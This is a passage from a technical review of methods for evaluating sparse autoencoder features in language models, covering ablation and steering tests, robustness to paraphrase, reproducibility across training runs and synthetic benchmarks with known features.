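Transferring or steering a few important features can change an answer even if the concept is spread over many others. Zero ablation is a stricter test, because the concept disappears only if the researcher has found all the features that carry it. Karvonen and colleagues built two tests on this idea.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with short biographies of, for example, professors and nurses:

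1. Train a linear classifier on the activations for male professors and female nurses only. It can succeed by using profession, gender or both.
2. Train a second classifier to recognise gender, and find the features that contribute most to its decisions. The main results use 20.
3. Set those features to zero and apply the first classifier to a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

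If the features contain gender and nothing about profession, the first classifier should get better at recognising profession. The score is

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_direct − A_biased)

where A_biased is the first classifier's accuracy before the ablation, A_ablated is its accuracy afterwards, and A_direct is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the three accuracies are 65%, 80% and 95%, the ablation has achieved half of the possible improvement, and the score is 0.5.

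Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need two correlated labels. The researcher trains a classifier for each of several classes, such as attorneys, dentists and architects, then ablates the features most relevant to one class at a time. The TPP score is the average drop in the matching classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others'. If those drops are 20 and 2 percentage points, the score is 18 points. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the accuracies in the opposite order, which would make a good dictionary's score negative.

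SCR and TPP are fast because the language model never has to run on the changed activations. This is also their main limitation as causal evidence, because the ablation affects a classifier that the researcher trained, not the text that the model writes. All three benchmark tests measure whether a dictionary separates concepts, but only RAVEL also tests whether the model's answers depend on the features.

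### Features that detect and features that promote

A feature may fire on passages that have little to do with the words it makes more likely. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly detect something in the text, from output features, which mainly promote certain words.

They start by multiplying each feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores. This calculation, known as the logit lens, gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly which are also on this list. For the output score, they steer the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability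 p, its weighted probability is

(1 − r / V) × p

and the output score is the increase in this quantity. For a token near the top of the ranking, the weight is close to 1, so the score is roughly the increase in its probability.

Two features from Gemma-2-2B show the difference. A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Moderate steering didn't produce text related to "primary", and strong steering made the model mostly repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of zero but an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

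Across 100 random features per layer in two Gemma 2 models, input scores were high in the first half of the layers, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. Few features scored highly on both, and those that did often promoted words that follow the word they detect. For example, one feature with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses". So a contract feature from an early layer may detect contracts well even if steering it never makes the model write one.

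Output scores help choose features for steering. Without a filter, the generated texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens, and using only features that scored above 0.9 raised this to 1.1 to 1.4. Random subsets of the same size brought no significant improvement. This comparison is partly circular because the output score and the success measure use the same list of tokens, but filtering also helped in a separate benchmark that rates text for presence of the concept, fluency and instruction-following. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best for producing it.

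### Labels based on output effects

Most automated labels describe only the passages that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared such labels with two kinds based on the model's output. Both kinds are short labels that a language model writes from a list of tokens. VocabProj lists the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and lowest for the feature. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

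One feature fires on passages about business and competition, but it makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Neither fact fully describes the feature, but together they suggest that it contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

They tested the labels in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. The output test was the three-way choice described earlier. Labels from activating passages generally did better on the input test, and labels from output effects did better on the output test. For SAE features from Gemma 2's residual stream, a judge matched the steered text to the usual label 49% of the time and to the VocabProj label 57%. Labels that combined all three sources did better than labels from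 any single source on both tests, with one exception on the input test.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features:

- In 41%, the labels were similar.
- In 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together.
- In 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label.
- In 13%, they had no clear relation.

The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

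Output labels can also help find inputs that activate features that never fired on the original texts. In a sample of 1,850 such features, the team activated 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one other token. These activations show that the features are not dead, but a response to such an unusual prompt is little evidence that a feature matters in normal text.

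### Directions that match but never fire

In a July 2026 audit, Bal tested the gap between direction and activity in a toy model, where the true features are known. The model compressed 32 true features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal found the learned feature with the closest direction, ignoring sign, then ablated and steered it and measured the change in the model's output. The audit covered two TopK dictionaries, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13.

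In the poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 best matches never fired when their true feature was present. Most of the 17 were poor matches. The paper identifies only one, at 0.92, as above the standard recovery threshold, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, and over several training runs this type of dictionary recovered an average of only two or three of the 22 features. The abstract describes the result as up to 77% of the features that passed the threshold, but the 22 include every best match, however low its similarity.

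Bal then retrained both dictionaries with a more reproducible procedure and counted only the matches above the bar:

| | k = 4 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| True features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the match never fires | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median specificity of ablation | 134 | 68 |
| Median specificity of steering | 38 | 17 |

These counts are the better evidence. They also show how much the results depend on the training run, since the "poor" dictionary now recovered 18 features. The silent matches were clear matches, with cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998 in the good dictionary and between 0.986 and 0.9995 in the other.

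The cause was a pair of true features that point in opposite directions. Suppose the two features are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the SAE learns the single direction (1, 0) for both. The encoder's total is 1 when the first is present and −1 when the second is, and the encoder sets negative totals to zero. The learned feature therefore fires only for the first, although its direction matches both perfectly if the sign is ignored. In the good dictionary, one learned feature fired on every sample of true feature 1, with an ablation specificity of 535, and on no sample of true feature 8. A better SAE would not fix this, because it would only learn the shared line more precisely.

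Bal calls this a failure of reading, because the encoder does not detect the true feature. Writing still worked, since forcing the learned feature to a negative value added the direction (−1, 0) and raised true feature 8 in the output, with a specificity of 310. The two dictionaries contained five such pairs, and in all five, ablation had no effect while steering had a specificity of at least 143. However, the encoder never outputs negative values, so the steering result depends on a setting that does not occur in normal use.

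A match can also stay inactive because it repeatedly fails to rank in the top k. One feature in the k = 13 dictionary was so close to the cut-off that slightly different rounding on a Windows computer changed the count from 3 of 18 to 4 of 19.

The toy results don't show how often such silent matches occur in language models. The finding about opposite pairs comes from one training run, and nobody knows how common such pairs are in real activations. Before any intervention, a researcher can check for silent matches with little effort by running the encoder on inputs that contain the concept and counting how often the feature fires.

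Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. That model has no known true features to match, so for each of 83 concepts, Bal wrote eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matches never fired (14%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 58%).

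The other GPT-2 results are more worrying. The median specificity was 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering, so the typical match affected its own concept's words little more than the words of other concepts. One learned feature was also the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The dictionary may be at fault, but the directions may be too, since eight short prompts are a crude way to define a concept.

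### Do interventions create unnatural states?

An intervention may put the model into a state that no real text would produce. The output then shows how the model reacts to that state, and this reaction may be unrelated to how the model normally works. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that most conceivable interventions have this problem. To address it, they patch in values that the feature takes on another input.

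This helps, but the combination of values can still be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the natural activations for a class lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They also measured a shift away from natural activations in three common methods, including plain SAE reconstruction.

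The shift is harmless if the later layers ignore it, as with the directions for which Wd = 0. It is harmful if it activates a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct an example with activations of four entries and two classes:

- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

One unit in the next layer adds the first two entries, subtracts the last two and sets negative results to zero. It outputs zero on all four inputs. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B input, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and this alone makes the network answer "A". The answer changed through a unit that the network never uses on real inputs, but the researcher would conclude that the difference vector carries the network's own distinction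 between the classes.

In an extended version of the example, the same change gives the expected answer in some contexts and a third, wrong answer in others. An intervention that seems to work on one set of prompts can therefore fail on another.

The objection is a good reason to distrust strong steering in particular. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Ablation is milder, since most features are at zero on most tokens anyway, although a lease with the contract feature switched off may still be an unnatural combination. Several precautions reduce the risk:

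- Keep the feature's value within the range seen on real text.
- Measure how far the changed activations are from natural ones.
- Check whether the change activates later units that are silent on natural inputs.
- Repeat the test in varied contexts.

Grant and colleagues also trained interventions to stay close to natural activations. In an artificial task, this reduced a measure of the shift away from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones, so such precautions can't rule out a misleading result. Agreement between a mild ablation, a patch from real text and moderate steering is much more convincing than a result from any one of them, because the three methods disturb the model in different ways.

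### Can other components hide the effect?

An ablation with no effect may also mislead, because other parts of the model could be making up for the loss of a feature that matters. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another increased its contribution and partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour for individual attention heads in several models.

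Suppose the contract feature adds 1.0 to the model's score for "tenant". When a researcher ablates the feature, a later layer adds 0.7 more than before, so the score falls by only 0.3. This drop is the total effect of removing the feature. The researcher can measure the direct effect, the 1.0 that the feature contributes in the intact model, by holding the later layers at the values they had before the ablation. Holding them fixed also puts the model in an unnatural state, so the previous objection applies to the direct effect.

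The evidence for compensation concerns whole layers and attention heads, and *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether features compensate in the same way. But features can also be redundant for a simpler reason. If the SAE has split the concept of contracts across several features, or if a lease feature has absorbed part of it, ablating the main contract feature leaves much of the information intact. Ablating the related features together, as SCR does with 20 at a time, addresses this. If the group has a large effect but each member alone has almost none, the members are redundant rather than irrelevant.

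The position of the ablation also matters. As in the first-letter test for absorption, an ablation in a later layer may have little effect because the model has already copied the information to another token. Testing several layers and tokens shows whether this is the reason.

Compensation can't explain every null result. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* describes it as imperfect and noisy, so it should usually leave some effect behind. It also can't explain Bal's silent features, because the toy model has only one step after the SAE and the ablation changed nothing that step could compensate for. If a contract feature fires, and ablating it together with closely related features at several layers has no more effect than ablating matched features, the model most likely doesn't use it for the outputs tested.

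## Whether features survive rewording, new data and retraining

The checks so far used particular texts and one trained SAE, so a contract feature that passes them may still not survive rewording, new data or retraining. For rewording, the researcher changes a passage without changing its meaning and compares the features that fire before and after. For new data, they measure the feature's precision and recall on texts from another source. For retraining, they train a second SAE and look for a feature with nearly the same direction.

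### Replacing one word

The simplest measure of the effect of rewording is the overlap between the most active features before and after the change. If I_k(z) is the set of the k features with the highest activation values, then

overlap = |I_k(z) ∩ I_k(z′)| / k

Suppose the five most active features on a lease are those for contracts, property, money, landlords and formal English. If someone changes "rent" to "payment" and a banking feature replaces the landlord feature, four of the five remain, so the overlap is 80%. Overlap ignores how strongly each feature activates, so losing the weakest of the five counts as much as losing the strongest.

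Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, used this measure on five SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. They had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. They then added "The previous sentence is about" to every version and recorded the features at the last token. The average overlap with the original was between 66% and 73%. For comparison, they selected pairs of unrelated texts that shared less than 30% or 35% of their features, depending on the model.

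They also tested whether a synonym would switch individually chosen features on or off, and it never did. This seems to contradict the first result, but they tried to switch off only the most active features and switch on only the least active, many of which were probably dead. The overlap measure covered roughly all the active features, including the weakest, so the features that come and go are probably mostly weak. A contract feature that fires at medium strength could be stable or could come and go, so it needs its own test.

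Some of the lost overlap may be correct behaviour, because few synonyms mean exactly the same thing. The texts also had only 5 to 30 tokens, so one word was a sizeable part of each.

### A fragile feature or a changed model

When a contract feature stops activating on a reworded lease, the encoder may have missed information that is still in the activation vector. Or the model may no longer represent the passage as a contract, in which case the feature's inactivity is accurate. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the SAE alone, so they train a linear classifier (a probe) to detect contracts from the model's raw activations and apply it to both versions of the lease. The feature is fragile if the probe still detects a contract in the reworded version. If the probe fails too, the model's representation of the passage has probably changed.

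Li and colleagues ran such a probe on inputs they had altered to disturb the features, but not on the synonym versions. The share of cases the probe missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than 2. However, their probes detected broad categories, such as whether a headline was about business, and would miss a subtler change. Nobody therefore knows how much of the overlap lost to synonyms was lost in the model and how much in the SAE. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found in *At the Edge of Understanding* that even subtle typos make language models operate on more spurious concepts, which is a reason to suspect that some of the overlap was lost in the model.

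Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input affect features more than synonyms do, which matters for anyone who wants to use features to monitor a model.

### Sensitivity to similar texts

The overlap measure describes a whole set of features. For a single feature, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure how often it fires on new texts that resemble the ones that activate it. The procedure has four steps:

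1. Collect 15 passages that activate the feature, ten of them the strongest.
2. Give them to a language model, without any label, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Count the share on which the feature fires.

This share, the feature's sensitivity, estimates recall without a label. It can therefore detect when a coherent feature fails to activate on much of its concept, a fault that the label-free measures of monosemanticity miss.

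One study tested a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, using ten new texts per feature. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of their new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Ten texts is a small sample, so some of the 82 may have fired rarely by chance. A feature that fires on 70% of such texts overall would fire on half or fewer of ten about 15% of the time. It would fire on a fifth or fewer only about once in 600 attempts, so chance can't explain many of the 23.

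A low score could also mean that the language model wrote poor imitations. To check this, people compared new texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing whether each new text was generated or real. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real passages that had activated it.

The true share of insensitive features is probably higher than these figures. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages, and features that often stopped firing when their example passages were shortened. These rules excluded 79% of features in the million-feature dictionaries. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs they tested. Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity.

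### Competition for a fixed number of places

TopK SAEs have another cause. Because only k features can fire, a feature can go silent when its own score has hardly changed. Suppose k = 3, and a lease gives these scores:

| Feature | Original lease | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Property | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Money | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| Contract | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Formal English | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The contract feature fires on the original but not on the paraphrase, because formal English has overtaken it.

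Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features in GPT-2 small survive rewording. They had a language model paraphrase texts, checked the paraphrases by hand, and measured how often a feature that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase. Common features almost always did, but rare features, defined as those firing on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, often did not.

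To find the cause, they trained SAEs with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k. Quadrupling the size of the dictionary changed the result for rare features by less than two points. Raising k had a much larger effect:

| k | Rare features that still fired | Inputs with a near tie at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

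A larger k makes features less reliable because scores bunch together further down the ranking, so the last features selected score barely higher than those left out. Huang and colleagues divided active features into eight groups by their distance above the cut-off. After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the features in the nearest group dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so anyone who chose k by reconstruction error alone would have picked the least reliable setting.

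Part of the fall may come from the many weak activations that the average includes at k = 128 but would have excluded at k = 32, so a feature that fires strongly on leases need not have become less reliable. The test also averaged activations over all the tokens in a text, while the SAEs had learned from single tokens, which may have made the features look worse.

The problem is smaller in some models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of rare features that still fired fell only from 98.7% to 92.9% when the dictionary and k both grew fourfold. One training penalty is meant to keep a text's active features ranked above competing features on its paraphrase. It raised the share in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5% on texts not used to choose the penalty, but did not help in Gemma-2-9B.

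Some features should stop activating when a text is paraphrased. A feature that stands for the word "tenant", for example, should stop activating when the word is replaced with "renter". This result counts against a feature's label only if the label names a meaning rather than a specific word.

### Text from another source

A paraphrase test presents the same content in new words. An out-of-distribution test uses a different kind of text from the one where the researcher found the feature. If the researcher found the contract feature in American company filings, the new text might be handwritten tenancy agreements or software licences.

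The researcher chooses the feature and its firing threshold on the first source and then keeps both fixed. Choosing the best feature again on the second source would only test whether the dictionary contains some feature for the concept there. The share of contracts should be the same in both test sets, because precision depends on it. The researcher then compares the feature with a probe on the raw activations, trained on the first source and tested on both. If the feature's F1 falls from 76% to 50% while the probe's falls only from 90% to 85%, the model's activations still carry most of the information, but the feature captures much less of it. If the probe's F1 also falls to 55%, the new contracts are hard to recognise for any linear method trained on the old ones.

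Earlier work found that probes trained on SAE features generalise worse than probes trained on raw activations. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) suspected that SAEs learn shortcuts from words that often occur together. If "tenant" and "landlord" nearly always appear together in training passages, one feature can cover both without penalty. To break up these patterns, they replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." before running the language model, and trained the SAE on the resulting activations.

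Masking raised the average score of probes on SAE features across eight out-of-distribution datasets by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B. In the same SAEs, which had an L0 of 20, absorption also fell, but so did explained variance, slightly. The gains are modest, and probes on the raw activations still did better. The results are consistent with shortcuts causing some of this gap, but most of it must have another cause or need a stronger remedy than masking.

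By contrast, SAE features from vision models did better than the original embeddings on out-of-distribution classification in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025). Using an SAE therefore doesn't always lead to poor generalisation, but these tasks differ too much from those where SAE features generalised poorly for the comparison to show which difference matters.

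Data from a new source may also be unlike the SAE's training data, whichever feature is being studied. Researchers can look for signs of this without labels by measuring the reconstruction error on each input. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses this error to decide when to steer an image model. If the SAE reconstructs an image's embedding too poorly, the method doesn't steer and uses the original embedding. A high error is a good reason not to rely on the contract feature for that input, though a low error doesn't show that the feature works.

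### Matching features between two training runs

Training starts from random weights, and the random seed determines which ones. Two SAEs trained with different seeds could learn exactly the same features in a different order, so a researcher first has to work out which feature in one corresponds to which in the other. (Evaluating one fixed dictionary again with a new seed is a separate matter, which concerns noise in the score.)

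The usual measure is the cosine similarity between decoder directions. The simplest rule pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, but several features may then share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose two features from each run have these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
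| A2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The simple rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because those pairs total 1.82 and the alternative totals 1.45.

The algorithm pairs every feature with another, even when the two are dissimilar, so researchers also require a minimum cosine similarity, usually 0.7. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a match at 0.7 is almost certainly not a coincidence. But directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart, and only about half the squared length of one lies along the other, so the two features are related but not necessarily the same.

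Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. They run the matching algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights, and count a feature as shared only if both runs match it to the same feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this count, the average similarity to the nearest feature, and the share of features whose similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeds 0.7. Figures from different papers are hard to compare without knowing which of these measures each paper used.

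### Evidence that features do not recur

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. For an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features had 42% of their features in common. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features had 30% in common. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

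Some features with no close counterpart in the other run were still meaningful. Labels for these unmatched features had lower detection scores on average, but some scored well. For example, the label for a feature that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

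*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. It compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data came close to the reference on reconstruction and several other benchmarks. But under the strict matching rule, a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B shared only 2% of its features with the reference at 5 million vectors, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Two SAEs can therefore perform similarly on these benchmarks even when most of their features differ.

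These percentages would be easier to interpret alongside the overlap between two reference dictionaries, each trained on 500 million vectors. If that overlap were only 40%, 29% would be most of what could be expected. The runs also probably started from the same random weights, since two of the paper's three example matches have the same position in both dictionaries. With different seeds, the overlap would probably have been lower.

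Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the two sets of features become the same as the amount of data grows, but only under four conditions. The most doubtful condition is that every solution with the lowest possible training loss contains the same features.

### Unstable features in a stable space

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether SAE features reappear after retraining. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature had a similar direction in another run. The average was about 75%. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training for ten times as long as usual still left about 8% unstable.

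Removing the stable features damaged both reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, even though the team removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for their firing less often. Labels for unstable features more often described surface patterns such as word fragments.

The individual unstable features did not recur across runs, but together they covered largely the same space in each one. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features accounted well for the unstable features in other runs. To see how this can happen, suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle and an SAE has six features to cover it. Six directions at 60-degree intervals do equally well wherever the first one points, so each run can settle on a different rotation while still finding the plane of the circle.

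Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. They placed 80 true features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker, because the unstable features there effectively spread over about 60% of the dimensions, far more than a plane. The team doesn't claim that this effect explains every unstable feature.

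### The recovery principle for common features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a model does have a definite set of features, and that dictionaries recover the common ones first. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a stock of M. They then prove that a dictionary with only m features, trained with the right sparsity to a nearly optimal error, contains a close match for feature i whenever

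p_i ≥ C × T(m)

Here p_i is how often the feature occurs, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary or the stock. A feature is safe if it occurs often enough relative to the combined frequency of the features that don't fit in the dictionary. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more features become safe.

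The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for the first √(m/C) features. Even with C = 1, the guarantee covers only the 64 most common features for a dictionary of 4,096, and the 362 most common for a dictionary of 131,072.

The experiments found far more agreement than this. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Its directions mostly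 did not match at all across the same collections, and never more than 15% did, so similarity between the collections can't explain the SAE result.

The theory also predicts that general features that disappear as a dictionary grows will return when it grows further. For one embedding model, the dictionary with 512 features had a feature that caught 96% of words starting with "ab", along with other words starting with "a". In the 2,048-feature dictionary, the corresponding feature caught only 24% of the "ab" words, because narrower features had replaced it on the others. At 131,072 features, a general "a" feature caught 95% of them, alongside a separate "ab" feature. But the dip disappeared when the team let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per text as the largest one. Allowing too few active features, rather than the size of the dictionary, may therefore have caused the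 splitting.

### How both findings can be true

The two groups of studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Seventy percent of a 4,096-feature dictionary is about 3,000 features, which is about 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. The same small set of features can appear in every run while most of a large dictionary varies from run to run. The number of shared features can also grow while the percentage falls. Paulo and Belrose's figures of 42% and 30% correspond to about 14,000 and 39,000 shared features, though these come from different models.

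Frequency partly explains which features recur. In all three studies that examined it, more common features tended to recur more, but Paulo and Belrose also found many unmatched features that fired more often than features shared by all nine runs.

Those features may not meet the theory's assumptions. The proof requires that no feature in any small group be even approximately a linear combination of the others, and any three directions in a plane break this rule. The recovery principle could therefore hold for most of a model's features, while the ones Gerasimov and colleagues describe remain ambiguous at any dictionary size because they are crowded into a shared space.

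The methods also differ. Peng and colleagues mainly compared decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match. An embedding model's output mostly represents what a text is about, while activations inside a language model also encode grammar, position and predictions of the next word. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream. Training dictionaries there with several seeds at each of several sizes would show whether common features that don't match in small dictionaries do match in larger ones.

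### Is a feature that does not return false?

If the contract feature has no match in a second run, that alone is weak evidence against it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about 25% of features were missing from a typical second run, but only 10% were unstable, meaning they appeared in at most one run in twenty. So about 60% of the missing features would have appeared more often than that. Several further runs give a much better estimate of how often a feature appears than one does.

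If the feature is still missing, the second dictionary may have split it into separate features for leases and licences, used its limited capacity on other rare concepts, or covered the same space with different directions. The researcher can check by trying to rebuild the missing direction from a few of the second dictionary's features. If this works, the second run has found the same information and organised it differently. The researcher can then still claim that the model represents contracts, but not that this particular direction is the model's own unit for them.

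Recurrence across training runs doesn't prove that a feature is correct, because every run has the same objective and can make the same mistake. Alexis D. (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with known features. Every run ended in the same kind of solution. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions typically had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 to the true ones. Training also pushes small dictionaries to merge concepts that occur together, whatever the random seed. In one of Peng and colleagues' dictionaries, a single feature covered mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Their largest dictionary separated the three.

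The language model itself provides better evidence about the contract feature, because it stays the same whichever SAE the researcher trains. If ablating the feature has a specific effect on contract words, that effect is real even if no other SAE learns the direction.

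## Tests with known answers and random controls

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same language model can learn mostly different features, and the model's true features aren't known, so researchers can't check which SAE is right. A high score is also hard to interpret by itself. If a dictionary scores 0.90 for interpretability, a bad dictionary might have scored 0.85. To address the first problem, researchers can build artificial activations from features they choose and check whether an SAE recovers them. To address the second, they can make part of a dictionary random, so that it learns much less from training, and run the usual tests on it for comparison. Korznikov and colleagues did both in February 2026.

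### 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions

For the artificial data, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. They made each activation vector by switching each feature on or off at random, so that about 20 were active, then giving the active ones a strength and adding them up. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct settings of 3,200 features and an L0 of 20. A true feature counted as recovered if any learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. Few features could be recovered by chance under this rule, because the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.35.

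In the easier version, where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, yet all three still explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK differs only in setting its limit per batch, so a seemingly minor difference can determine whether an SAE finds the true features.

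In the more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Explained variance therefore did not reflect the roughly fivefold difference in recovery.

The recovered features were almost all among the most common, as Peng and colleagues' recovery principle would suggest. The percentages therefore make the results look worse than they are, because they count rare and common features equally. If the recovered features are exactly the most common ones, 8% of the features account for about 55% of all firings, and TopK's 43% account for nearly 99%. The other designs still missed the features behind nearly half of the firings, which is a serious failure.

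### Measuring recovery

The 0.8 rule lets one learned feature count more than once. If two true features are 73 degrees apart, a direction midway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with both, so a feature that merges two concepts could count as recovering each of them. Because the rule is this lenient, the low figures for three of the designs are more convincing.

*SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on artificial data, uses stricter measures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, pair learned and true features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm and average the similarities of the pairs:

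GT-MCC = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ |w · d|

Here w is a learned direction and d is the true direction paired with it, both of length one. The name is short for ground-truth mean correlation coefficient and comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which uses the benchmark to audit other scores. A perfect dictionary scores 1, but a random one scores about 0.15 on the benchmark's standard data, because each learned direction can be matched to the closest of many true ones.

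GT-MCC depends only on the decoder. It also ignores sign, so it would count as correct the silent matches in Bal's toy model, where one direction stood for two opposite features. GT-F1 covers the encoder by computing the F1 score of each learned feature as a detector of its best-matching true feature, then averaging over the dictionary. If a learned feature has exactly the right direction but fires on only half of the inputs where the true feature is present, and never elsewhere, its similarity is 1. Its precision is also 1, but its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67.

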